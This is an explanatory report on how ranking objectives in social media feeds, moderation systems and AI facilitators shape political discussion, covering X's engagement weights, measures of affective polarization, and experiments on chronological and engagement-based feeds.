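# Choosing ranking objectives for AI systems that mediate political discussion

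## Ranking objectives and the AI systems that apply them

A ranking objective is the quantity that a system is designed to maximize when it orders, adds or removes posts, or when it decides how to intervene in a discussion. The most familiar ones are used on social media. X, Facebook and Instagram have far more posts for each user than anyone could read, so software chooses which to show and in what order. Large platforms mostly use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the clicks, likes, replies, shares or viewing time that a model predicts they will get. Many also offer a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers have proposed other objectives, such as bridging-based ranking, which rewards posts that win approval from people on opposing political sides.

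Political posts are a minority of what these systems rank. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) classified posts published between 2012 and 2023 by the public pages and groups that about 1,100 American users followed. About 18% were political. That figure describes what the pages and groups published, not what the ranked feed showed, and earlier work they cite puts the share on Twitter, now X, as high as a third. The objective that ranks political posts therefore usually has to work for posts on other subjects too, such as recipes and football.

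### How a feed is built

X published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, trace a request through it. When a user opened the "For You" feed, the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers. A simple statistical model cut the pool down. A larger neural network then took in several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For each remaining post it estimated the probability that this user would like it, repost it, reply to it, visit the author's profile, watch the video or respond negatively. The last step multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the products and sorted the posts by the total:

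$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that action. In 2023 X's weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that data can show to be wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment. Data can't settle whether a reply should count for as much as 27 likes.

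The judgment matters a good deal. Suppose three posts reach the last step for one user: an attack on a politician, an explainer about a housing bill and a friend's wedding photo. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's. According to Social Media Today, X published a new set in August 2026 that cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, left a like at 0.5 and put a repost at around 1.

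| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a politician | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.850 | 0.340 |
| Housing explainer | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.675 | 0.420 |
| Wedding photo | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.535 | 0.450 |

The attack's first score, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.04 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.06 = 0.85. The attack ranks first and the photo last under the old weights, and switching to the new weights reverses the order even though the user, the posts and the forecasts are the same.

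Weights can also be negative. In the August 2026 set, a predicted tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43, so a 1% chance of one takes 0.43 off a post's score. That would push both the attack and the explainer below zero.

Designers choose the form of the formula as well as its weights. Because the formula is a sum, likes can compensate at a fixed ratio for a post's expected lack of replies. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility, and they tested its effect by rebuilding X's 2023 system in a simulation fitted to posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility websites, and sometimes widened it. Holding down a post's score until its predicted replies and quotes passed a threshold narrowed the gap substantially. Nobody has tried that rule on a live feed, so the result is only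 a reason to look beyond the weights.

### Where AI mediates political discussion

Another ranking orders the comments under a post, and the argument over a political post often takes place in those comments. Facebook has a separate system for this, which its owner, Meta, lists among its documented AI systems. Comment ranking can use the same arithmetic as a feed, with comments in place of posts. In July 2026, X began prioritizing replies from people a user already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that the system had lacked data on which users follow each other, which made the reply section feel like a "battleground" full of strangers, according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026).

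Moderation systems decide whether a post stays up, carries a label or loses reach. Typically a classifier, meaning a model that scores a text for a property such as toxicity, estimates the probability $p$ that a post breaks a rule, and the system acts when $p$ passes a threshold. The objective here is a trade between two kinds of error. If removing an innocent post does harm $c_r$ and leaving up a violating one does harm $c_l$, removal is the better bet when

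$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_l}$$

Two platforms with the same classifier would run very different political discussions if they weighed its errors differently. A platform that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation should remove a post only when the estimated probability of a violation is above 0.8, while one that considers a missed violation four times as bad as a wrongful removal should remove it above 0.2.

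Other systems work on the conversation itself. A rewriting assistant uses a language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, to suggest different wording to the sender of an angry message. Its developer may want the new wording to be polite, to make the reader feel understood, or to preserve what the sender meant. These aims conflict, because the politest version of a message may drop the disagreement. An AI facilitator joins a group discussion and guides it by prompting participants, summarizing, or proposing statements the group could agree on. Its objective might be equal speaking time, staying on the subject, or reaching agreement by the end of the session.

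A system that drafts a common statement for a group needs a specified objective, because different objectives can select different drafts. Suppose a model predicts that one draft would win approval from 90% of the group's left-leaning members and 30% of its right-leaning members, and that a second draft would win 58% and 54%. If the two camps are equal in size, a system that maximizes average approval picks the first draft (60% against 56%), while one that maximizes approval in the less satisfied camp picks the second (54% against 30%).

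Developers of rewriters and facilitators often set the objective in a plain-language prompt. A facilitator's prompt could instruct the model to help the participants find a position they can all accept, stay neutral, and keep any one person from dominating. Because the prompt includes no weights for these goals, the model's behavior determines, message by message, how much agreement to give up for an equal hearing. The developer learns what that tradeoff is only by observing the model. Two models may resolve the same prompt differently, so a company that switches to a newer model can change the effective objective without changing the prompt.

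Developers can also combine formulas and prompts. For example, a developer can write a definition of hostility toward the opposing party, have a language model score every post against it from 0 to 1, and add that score to the feed formula with a negative weight. The same scores can be used for reranking, which changes the order of posts a platform has already selected for a user.

### Objective, signal and outcome

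Signals, objectives and outcomes are easy to confuse. A signal is something the system can observe, such as a reply. The objective is what the system maximizes, such as a weighted sum of predicted replies, likes and reposts. The outcome is the result somebody wants, such as users being glad of the time they spent or supporters of rival parties disliking each other less. Systems cannot measure these outcomes as they happen, so companies choose signals that they hope will rise and fall with them. Meta acknowledges in its overview of Facebook ranking that no single prediction perfectly measures value to the user, so it combines more than 100 prediction models, some trained on surveys that ask people whether a post was "worth your time".

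Replies can be a poor measure of the outcome a ranking system is meant to produce. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values and installed a browser extension that collected both their For You feed and their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they had chosen. Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect participants' stated values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

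What people reply to seems to explain most of this pattern. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people used them to engage with content at odds with their values, and the ranking system appeared to learn a lot from them. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior researcher, explains in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage sometimes in agreement and sometimes in anger, and that platforms treat both as a sign that they want more. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but Epstein told 404 Media he could not yet identify why.

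The study is observational, so it cannot show what the same people would have seen under other weights. Bier's response to it provides a little evidence on that question. He wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in the feed, and that X had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by multiplying that prediction by 15 when the post came from a friend. The figure comes from an executive's post on X, but the post is an admission from inside the company that the signal had not been working as intended, and it agrees with what the outside researchers found.

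Li and Gao interpret replies in nearly the opposite way. They class replies and quotes as slow, thoughtful engagement, and likes and reposts as fast reactions. In their election data, among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on low-credibility posts and 46.4% on high-credibility ones. Both findings can be true because they concern different outcomes. A platform has some reason to reward replies if it wants reliable sources near the top, but some reason to discount them if it wants feeds to match users' values.

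A ranking objective can also affect qualities of the feed that it does not explicitly target. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 demographic and political profiles. The For You feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning content than the chronological feed did. Because the accounts were artificial and the period was unusual, the differences may not be the same size for ordinary users in ordinary months. X's 2023 formula does not reward toxicity directly, but toxic posts probably draw reactions that it does reward.

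Facebook may have had a similar surprise in 2018, when it changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions and ranked posts from public pages lower. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the change sharply raised the political share of content, because non-political posts lost more visibility than political posts did. They inferred this from posts in the pages and groups that users followed, without seeing the users' feeds, so the size of the effect on actual users is uncertain.

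### How X, Facebook and Instagram rank posts in late 2026

X still adds up weighted predictions, but a different model now makes the predictions. In notes on its public code from May 2026, X describes the model as a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from Grok-1, a language model by X's sister company xAI. The adapted model predicts a user's reactions instead of the next word.

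The weights have changed several times since X published them in August. The commentator Peter Mick, who reads each release of the code with an AI model's help, lists the values as of early December in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. These values are his reading of the code, not a statement by the company.

| Predicted action | August 2026 (Social Media Today) | Early December 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
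| Copying the post's link | about 20 | 20 |
| Reply | about 5 | 20 between users who follow each other |
| Follow | about 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | −55.72 |
| Mute | −59 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order unchanged. For example, the penalty for "not interested" is equivalent to about 79 likes in December, down from 86, even though the raw penalty is larger.

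X is also trying to improve the signals it uses to rank posts. Mick reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, now automatically labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and that X says it does not count the predicted replies to a labeled post. He could not confirm that this rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code. In October X's owner, Elon Musk, said that the company was working on better predictions of how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X has not explained how much these predictions will count relative to the existing ones.

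Facebook ranks posts in a similar way. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system gathers posts from a user's friends, pages and groups, leaving out those flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model picks about 500. Further models then predict, among other things, whether the user will scroll past a post, open it full screen, or follow a link out of Facebook, and how long they will spend there. The system turns these predictions into a relevance score and sorts posts by it, with some adjustment to avoid long runs of one type. According to Meta's ranking overview, the system also ranks posts lower if it predicts they are problematic. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a parallel system that chooses public posts from sources the user does not follow. Meta names the predictions and groups them by how often it relies on them,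 but the overview gives no weights, so an outsider cannot redo the three-post example for Facebook.

Instagram, the third large platform, works similarly. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, also updated in June 2026, describes several machine learning models that together select and rank posts from the accounts a user has chosen. Suggested posts and advertisements are handled separately.

Language models played a smaller part in Meta's ranking than in X's, at least in the spring of 2026. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told an investor conference in March that using language models for ranking was a bet on the future, according to Digiday's *‘Not a big part of the work’*.

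## Choosing which polarization to reduce and how to measure it

People who want social media to be less polarizing can mean different things. One may want Democrats and Republicans to dislike each other less, another may want them to agree more about immigration, and a third may want fewer people to excuse political violence. A ranking system can improve one of these outcomes while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse, so its designer has to choose which outcome to target before choosing a ranking objective.

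### Six outcomes a system could aim at

Affective polarization is how much more people dislike the opposing party's supporters than their own. Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on policy questions. One can fall without the other, as when two neighbors become friends but disagree about abortion as much as ever. The two are still connected; according to *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans’ Political Beliefs*, a study of responses to COVID-19, hostility had little effect on people's views of issues that were already political, but it turned apparently neutral issues into partisan ones.

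People also misjudge how far apart they are. Rachel Kleinfeld writes in her research review for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) that American voters are less divided on policy than they think, and that the most politically engaged are the most mistaken. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) list further errors in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which reports on a trial that altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of Americans around the 2024 election. People overestimate how extreme and uniform their opponents' opinions are, and how much their opponents see them as extreme and less human. They also misjudge their own side's norms, expecting allies to punish anyone who engages with the other party.

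The last three items on the list are support for partisan violence, social trust and accuracy of belief. The questions below are shortened from Stray and colleagues' surveys, except the one on issues, which is invented.

| Outcome | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | How warmly do you feel toward supporters of each party, from 0 to 100? |
| Issue polarization | Should the government admit more immigrants or fewer? |
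| Misperception | How would an average supporter of the other party answer the question about violence? |
| Support for partisan violence | How justified is your party in using violence to advance its goals? |
| Social trust | Can you trust most people, or can you not be too careful? |
| Accuracy of belief | Which of these five headlines describe events that really happened last month? |

Misperception is a convenient target because researchers can check it against a right answer, for example by comparing what Democrats think Republicans believe with what Republicans report believing.

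### Why most designers aim at hostility

Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, invited researchers and practitioners to submit ideas for improving American political attitudes. They received 252, and the most common target was hostility toward the other party. Stray and colleagues give the usual reason for leaving disagreement alone, which is that conflict is a basic feature of democracy and the aim should be to make it constructive. There is also a practical reason, which is that bringing two camps closer on abortion requires changing somebody's mind about abortion, and a company that did this deliberately would be taking a side or pushing everyone toward the center. A company that tries to reduce hostility between opponents can at least claim to be neutral on policy.

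That claim can be challenged because anger can be legitimate too. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* (Alam and Gill, 2024) describes hostility toward the other party as blame for its members' beliefs and actions, and people sometimes deserve blame. Suppose a governing party takes the vote away from a minority and its supporters cheer. It would be reasonable for members of that minority to rate those supporters at 5 out of 100. A feed that raised the rating to 30 might also weaken their will to organize. Ranking angry posts lower would most disadvantage whichever side had more to be angry about at the time.

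No survey question fully answers this objection, but a designer can choose a narrower target. One option is to ask about feelings toward ordinary voters and not politicians. Most studies do not specify whether they mean the other party's voters or its leaders, according to the review *Interventions to Reduce Animosity*. Another option is to reduce misperceptions, since correcting a false belief about opponents removes only the anger that depended on it.

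### Questions, indices and behavior

The standard instrument is the feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. It is quick, and American researchers have used it since the 1970s, so there is a long record to compare against. But it is crude, because different emotional changes can produce similar ratings. Alam and Gill tested a message about how life experiences shape political beliefs, and both Democrats and Republicans rated the other side more warmly afterwards. When asked about specific emotions, Democrats reported more compassion, while Republicans reported less anger, disgust and contempt but no increase in compassion.

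Social distance questions ask about contact, for instance how comfortable the respondent would be having friends from the other party. Researchers often combine several questions into an index so that the quirks of any one matter less. Stray and colleagues standardized each answer, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (SD), so that a 7-point scale and a 100-point scale could be added together. With $T$ for thermometer ratings and $F$ for comfort with friends, both standardized, their index of affective polarization was

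$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{T_{in} - T_{out}}{2} + \frac{F_{in} - F_{out}}{2}\right)$$

In the trial's preregistration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2024) wrote only that they would standardize the four answers and add them up. Without the minus signs, that total rises when a respondent warms to either party, so it would measure general friendliness. The final analysis used the conventional subtraction, and the published account acknowledges that the preregistration did not specify it precisely. Including the formula in the preregistration would have avoided the ambiguity.

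Surveys taken weeks apart can miss feelings that come and go within an hour, so Stray and colleagues also inserted one question a week into participants' feeds. These questions asked participants, for example, to rate the out-party on a 0-to-10 thermometer or to say whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. The study detected no effects on the answers, but relatively few people responded, so this is weak evidence that nothing changed.

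All of these instruments rely on self-reports. Voelkel and colleagues added a test with real money, giving each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger who supported the other party. Untreated participants gave away 17.6 cents on average. The 25 treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents, or 4.4% of the 50 cents, which is close to their effect on the thermometer. Treatments that raised thermometer ratings more also tended to raise generosity more, with a correlation of 0.83. This is good evidence that thermometer ratings reflect something real. But participants could have guessed the purpose of the game too, so the result doesn't rule out a wish to please the researchers.

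### What a narrower gap can hide

Researchers usually report affective polarization as a gap, the in-party rating minus the out-party rating. A hypothetical respondent who rates her own party's supporters 75 and the other party's 25 has a gap of 50. Those ratings are fairly typical in the United States. After the 2024 election, Democrats rated fellow Democrats 75.9 on average and Republicans rated Democrats 30.3, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report*. At least four different changes would cut the respondent's gap to 40.

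| | In-party | Out-party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Warms to opponents | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| Cools toward allies | 65 | 25 | 40 |
| Does some of both | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Cools toward everyone | 55 | 15 | 40 |

Most people who fund or build a depolarizing feed probably have the first change in mind. In the second, she likes her opponents no better and is less attached to her own side. That could be healthy if it makes her readier to criticize her party's leaders, or a loss if the party gave her a sense of belonging. In the last, she dislikes her opponents more than before, but the change would look like a success if a report gave only the gap.

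The participants whose feeds Stray and colleagues altered became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own, so only part of the 1.5-point fall in the gap between their ratings of the two parties came from greater goodwill. Anyone testing a ranking objective should report both ratings as well as the gap.

### Converting points into standard deviations

An effect in SDs is the change in points divided by the spread of the outcome among people:

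$$d = \frac{\text{change in points}}{\text{SD of the outcome}}$$

Among untreated participants in Voelkel and colleagues' study, hostility had an SD of 20.5 points on a 100-point scale. The average treatment reduced hostility by 5.0 points, or about 0.24 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person is then less hostile than about 60% of untreated people. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

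The same change in points can convert to different effects in standard deviations (SD), depending on the measure. Suppose out-party ratings in some sample have an SD of 20, and the gap between in-party and out-party ratings, which varies more because it combines two ratings, has an SD of 30. If every respondent warmed to the other side by 10 points, the effect would be 0.5 SD on the out-party rating but only 0.33 SD on the gap.

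For the same reason, dividing one published figure by another is a mistake unless both describe the same measure. Stray and colleagues report a fall of 0.027 SD in their index and of 1.5 points in the thermometer gap. Because the index includes the friendship questions and the gap does not, dividing the second figure by the first gives a meaningless SD of 56 points.

### How large an effect to expect

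Two large American studies provide benchmarks. In one, Voelkel and colleagues randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to one of 25 short online treatments or to a control group. Twenty-three of the treatments reduced partisan hostility. The most effective, a video of British people with opposing politics getting to know each other, reduced it by 10.5 points. A text describing most Americans as an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict was almost as effective. Explaining why opponents hold their views usually had a smaller effect.

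Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found a similar average effect of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. About three-quarters of that effect was gone after a week and nearly all of it after two, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025). Voelkel and colleagues found that about 32% of the effect on hostility remained after two weeks, but the ten treatments they followed up included the seven that had worked best.

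Both research teams compare their results with the long rise in American hostility. Voelkel and colleagues estimate that rise at about 0.6 points a year, so their average effect of 5 points equals about eight years of the trend. The comparison gives a useful sense of scale, but a treatment that wears off within weeks has not reversed eight years of change. Stray and colleagues use the same yearly rate to equate their 1.5-point effect with two and a half years of the trend, although they apply it to the gap between the parties and Voelkel and colleagues apply it only to feelings about opponents.

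Comparing a ranking system's effect with that of a video measured minutes after viewing would be unfair to the ranking system. Unlike people in a paid survey, people scrolling a feed may not focus on the material, and Stray and colleagues took their final measurements after months of altered feeds. The better comparison is the video's effect after it has decayed to a point or two. A feed can also keep having an effect for as long as the company leaves the objective in place.

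It is unclear whether continuous exposure helps. Holliday and colleagues ran two new experiments, one that gave 3,500 people several treatments at once and one that gave more than 5,000 people repeated "booster" doses. Neither produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. They conclude that lasting change probably requires different behavior from political leaders and different incentives. Stray and colleagues reply that a ranking algorithm is one of those incentives, since politicians and journalists adapt to what it rewards. This is plausible, but their trial could not test it because it changed what participants saw without changing what anyone else had reason to post.

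### Whether less hostility protects democracy

Reducing hostility may be worthwhile for its own sake, because it can make friendships and workplaces easier. Many people have a larger reason for wanting it. They expect citizens who hate their opponents to excuse attacks on democracy. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021), in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*, argue for such a link, using support for constitutional protections such as checks and balances as one measure. The reasoning is that people who despise their opponents may think them less deserving of those protections.

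Much of the older evidence was correlational, and people who feel strongly about their party might be both more hostile and less principled without one causing the other. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, therefore changed people's hostility experimentally to test its effects. In four of their five surveys, participants played a game with a supposed supporter of the other party, who could send them money. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and participants decided how much to return. Participants were randomly assigned to receive either a large share or nothing three rounds in a row, and they believed their partisanship was the main reason.

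Participants whom the other player trusted felt much warmer toward the other party and more comfortable mixing with its members. They did not support democratic norms or bipartisanship more than before, or hold their own representatives in Congress more accountable. The fifth survey replaced the game with corrections of misperceptions and a reflection on a friendship across party lines, to check that the result did not depend on the game.

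These experiments mostly lowered hostility toward opponents, so they can't show what happens when hostility rises. They also measured consequences immediately, though effects on norms might take years to build up. And because they left feelings about the respondent's own party largely unchanged, they are no basis for predicting what happens when a feed makes people like their own party less.

Voelkel and colleagues compared effects across all 25 treatments to test whether hostility drives antidemocratic attitudes. If it does, the treatments that reduce hostility most should also reduce those attitudes most.

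| Attitude | Correlation with the effect on hostility |
|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 0.73 |
| Avoidance of opponents | 0.71 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | 0.60 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.56 |
| Biased judgment of politicized facts | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 |

Academics in the field had predicted correlations of 0.46 for both undemocratic practices and violence. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 25 treatments. For undemocratic practices, a rough 95% interval around the 0.25 estimate runs from −0.16 to 0.59, so the academics could still be right. The interval for violence is about −0.41 to 0.38, which excludes their prediction.

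Some treatments improved one outcome but worsened another. The "exhausted majority" text cut hostility by 10.2 points but increased support for undemocratic practices. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for violence by 2.3 points, and this increase was concentrated among the most conservative Republicans. Correcting people's exaggerated ideas about the other side was more dependable, since it reduced support for both undemocratic practices and violence.

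The correlation of 0.56 gives some reason to expect a democratic benefit, because it suggests that less hostile voters are less willing to back a rule-breaking candidate from their own party. But only the four treatments with the largest effects on hostility, each around 9 points or more, produced a detectable change in that willingness, so a feed that moves ratings by a point or two is unlikely to change it. Consistent with this, Stray and colleagues found that affective polarization fell and social trust rose, but they found no effect on support for partisan violence. A designer mainly concerned with violence or election denial should choose an objective for that outcome and measure it directly.

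All of this evidence is American, and the link may be stronger elsewhere. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment that Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues ran in nine democracies. They told some participants that supporters of rival parties have a lot in common and asked them to write down three similarities. In six countries, this raised ratings of the least-liked party's supporters by 3 to 10 points. Across the whole sample, these participants became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of opponents' democratic rights, but no less accepting of aggression.

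Berntzen calls the causal relationship clear, but it varied a good deal by country. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden at least one attitude toward the political system improved, while in Italy several got worse. These attitudes changed little in the United States, but the exercise had warmed Americans toward their opponents by only about 3 points, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The American result therefore provides little evidence about whether a larger reduction in hostility would have helped.

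## Engagement, time order and stated preferences as objectives

Predicted engagement, time order and stated preferences (what users say they want to see) are ranking objectives that a designer can adopt without a theory of what makes people hostile. Each changes which political posts people see, though none is designed to produce a political outcome. On X, the choice between predicted engagement and time order also changed some people's opinions on policy. All the evidence comes from the United States.

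### What engagement-based ranking adds

Hostile political posts may appear in a feed because engagement-based ranking promotes them, as critics say, or because the user follows hostile accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated these causes by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order.

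About 8.5% of posts in the chronological feed expressed hostility toward the author's political opponents, compared with 11.6% of the posts the algorithm picked (0.24 SD). The political posts it picked were also much angrier (0.75 SD). Participants said the algorithm's picks made them feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). More than three-quarters of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, but right-leaning users also felt worse about their opponents.

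Participants reported their feelings straight after each post, and such feelings may fade quickly, so these figures don't show that the algorithm made anyone lastingly more hostile. The 0.24 SD also can't be compared with the average effect of the same size that Voelkel and colleagues found, because Milli and colleagues divided by the spread between participants' chronological feeds, not the spread of people's feelings.

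The audit also tested whether users wanted the posts the algorithm showed them. For each post, participants said whether they wanted to see posts like it, which the researchers scored as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The algorithm averaged slightly higher than time order over all posts (0.53 against 0.51) but lower on political posts (0.47 against 0.52). Both differences are small, and on balance participants wanted the political posts in either feed. Still, the political result is some evidence against using engagement to measure what users want, because time order scored higher without predicting anything about them.

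### Which reactions the system counts

An audit of a single moment cannot show how users' reactions change later rankings. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied this feedback loop on their own small news site. Participants saw ten articles about one event, two from each of five political positions from extreme left to extreme right. They clicked on one and then said whether they would like it, share it, both or neither.

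The researchers first measured three habits in 432 participants, using shuffled lists of articles. Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%, so the top article had a little over twice the chance of the bottom one. People preferred articles from their own political position. People at the political extremes liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, while moderates and centrists liked or shared 30% to 40%.

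The site then ranked articles by popularity. Left, center and right readers each had a list, and every click added points to the article's score on each list:

$$\Delta p = \begin{cases} 1 + \eta h & \text{on the list of the reader's own group} \\ (1-\lambda)(1 + \eta h) & \text{on the other two lists} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the reader liked or shared the article and 0 if not, $\eta$ is the extra reward for a like or share, and $\lambda$ is the degree of personalization. At $\lambda = 0$ everybody sees the same list, and at $\lambda = 1$ each group's list does not depend on the other groups.

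The reward gives more influence to readers who react more often. With $\eta = 100$, a reader who reacts to half of the articles they open adds 51 points per click on average, while one who reacts to 35% adds 36. With no reward, each adds 1.

In a second experiment, 1,534 people used lists of articles that changed as others clicked. Some saw a shared ranking that counted only clicks ($\eta = 0$, $\lambda = 0$), and others saw a fully personalized one with a large reward for likes and shares ($\eta = 100$, $\lambda = 1$). The table shows the average position of each kind of article, with 1 at the top.

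| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Center | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalized, left readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalized, center readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalized, right readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Under the personalized ranking, left and right readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist news. Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, though on climate change the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between left and right readers' choices grew on every topic except gender policy.

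The shared ranking counted clicks, so it was also engagement-based, and it put centrist news at the top. The experiment is therefore evidence against rewarding likes and shares heavily while separating audiences, not against every use of engagement. It doesn't show which of the two changes mattered more, because the researchers made both at once. Their simulations, which predicted the experimental results well, suggest that personalization separated the two audiences more. The reward was also very large, since a liked article gained 101 times as many points as one that a reader only opened. The researchers measured what people clicked on in a paid task, not what they believed afterwards.

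### Time order on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Time order is also a ranking objective, and it favors accounts that post often. An account that posts 20 times a day takes up 20 times as much of a chronological feed as an account that posts once a day. A chronological feed needs no predictions, and many people think of it as what a platform would show if it left the feed alone. Researchers treat it this way too. For example, it was the control condition in the Bluesky trial that Northwestern University (2026) describes.

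The largest tests of time order come from a joint project by Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to chronological feeds for three months and kept the others on the usual algorithm. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Despite these changes, the researchers detected no effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

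Two related experiments kept Facebook's algorithm but changed what it could show. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They knew less about the news at the end, and their opinions did not detectably change.

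The other experiment targeted echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's political leaning. Among 23,377 users, this cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from sources with no clear leaning rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, and the share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Users saw a little less incivility and spent about as long on Facebook as before. They were more likely than users with unaltered feeds to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

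Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, and found no effect on any of them. Their study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on every attitude and, within the sample, to detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. The altered feeds that Stray and colleagues tested in 2024 reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD, so Nyhan and colleagues would probably have detected an effect of that size.

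One reason for the null results may be that the feeds contained little political content to rearrange. For the median American user, political posts made up 6.9% of what Facebook showed and news made up 6.7%. Election campaigns also reach people through television, friends and family, so three months of a different feed may have little effect by comparison.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

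The chronological feed's measured effects depend on the algorithm Guess and colleagues compared it with, and Facebook changed that algorithm during their experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to push down unreliable news. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using data on how often users viewed news links, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

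Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the algorithm's advantage without them would have been about 22%. This estimate is rough because the measures overlapped with only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. But it suggests that a good part of the apparent benefit of Facebook's algorithm could have been temporary.

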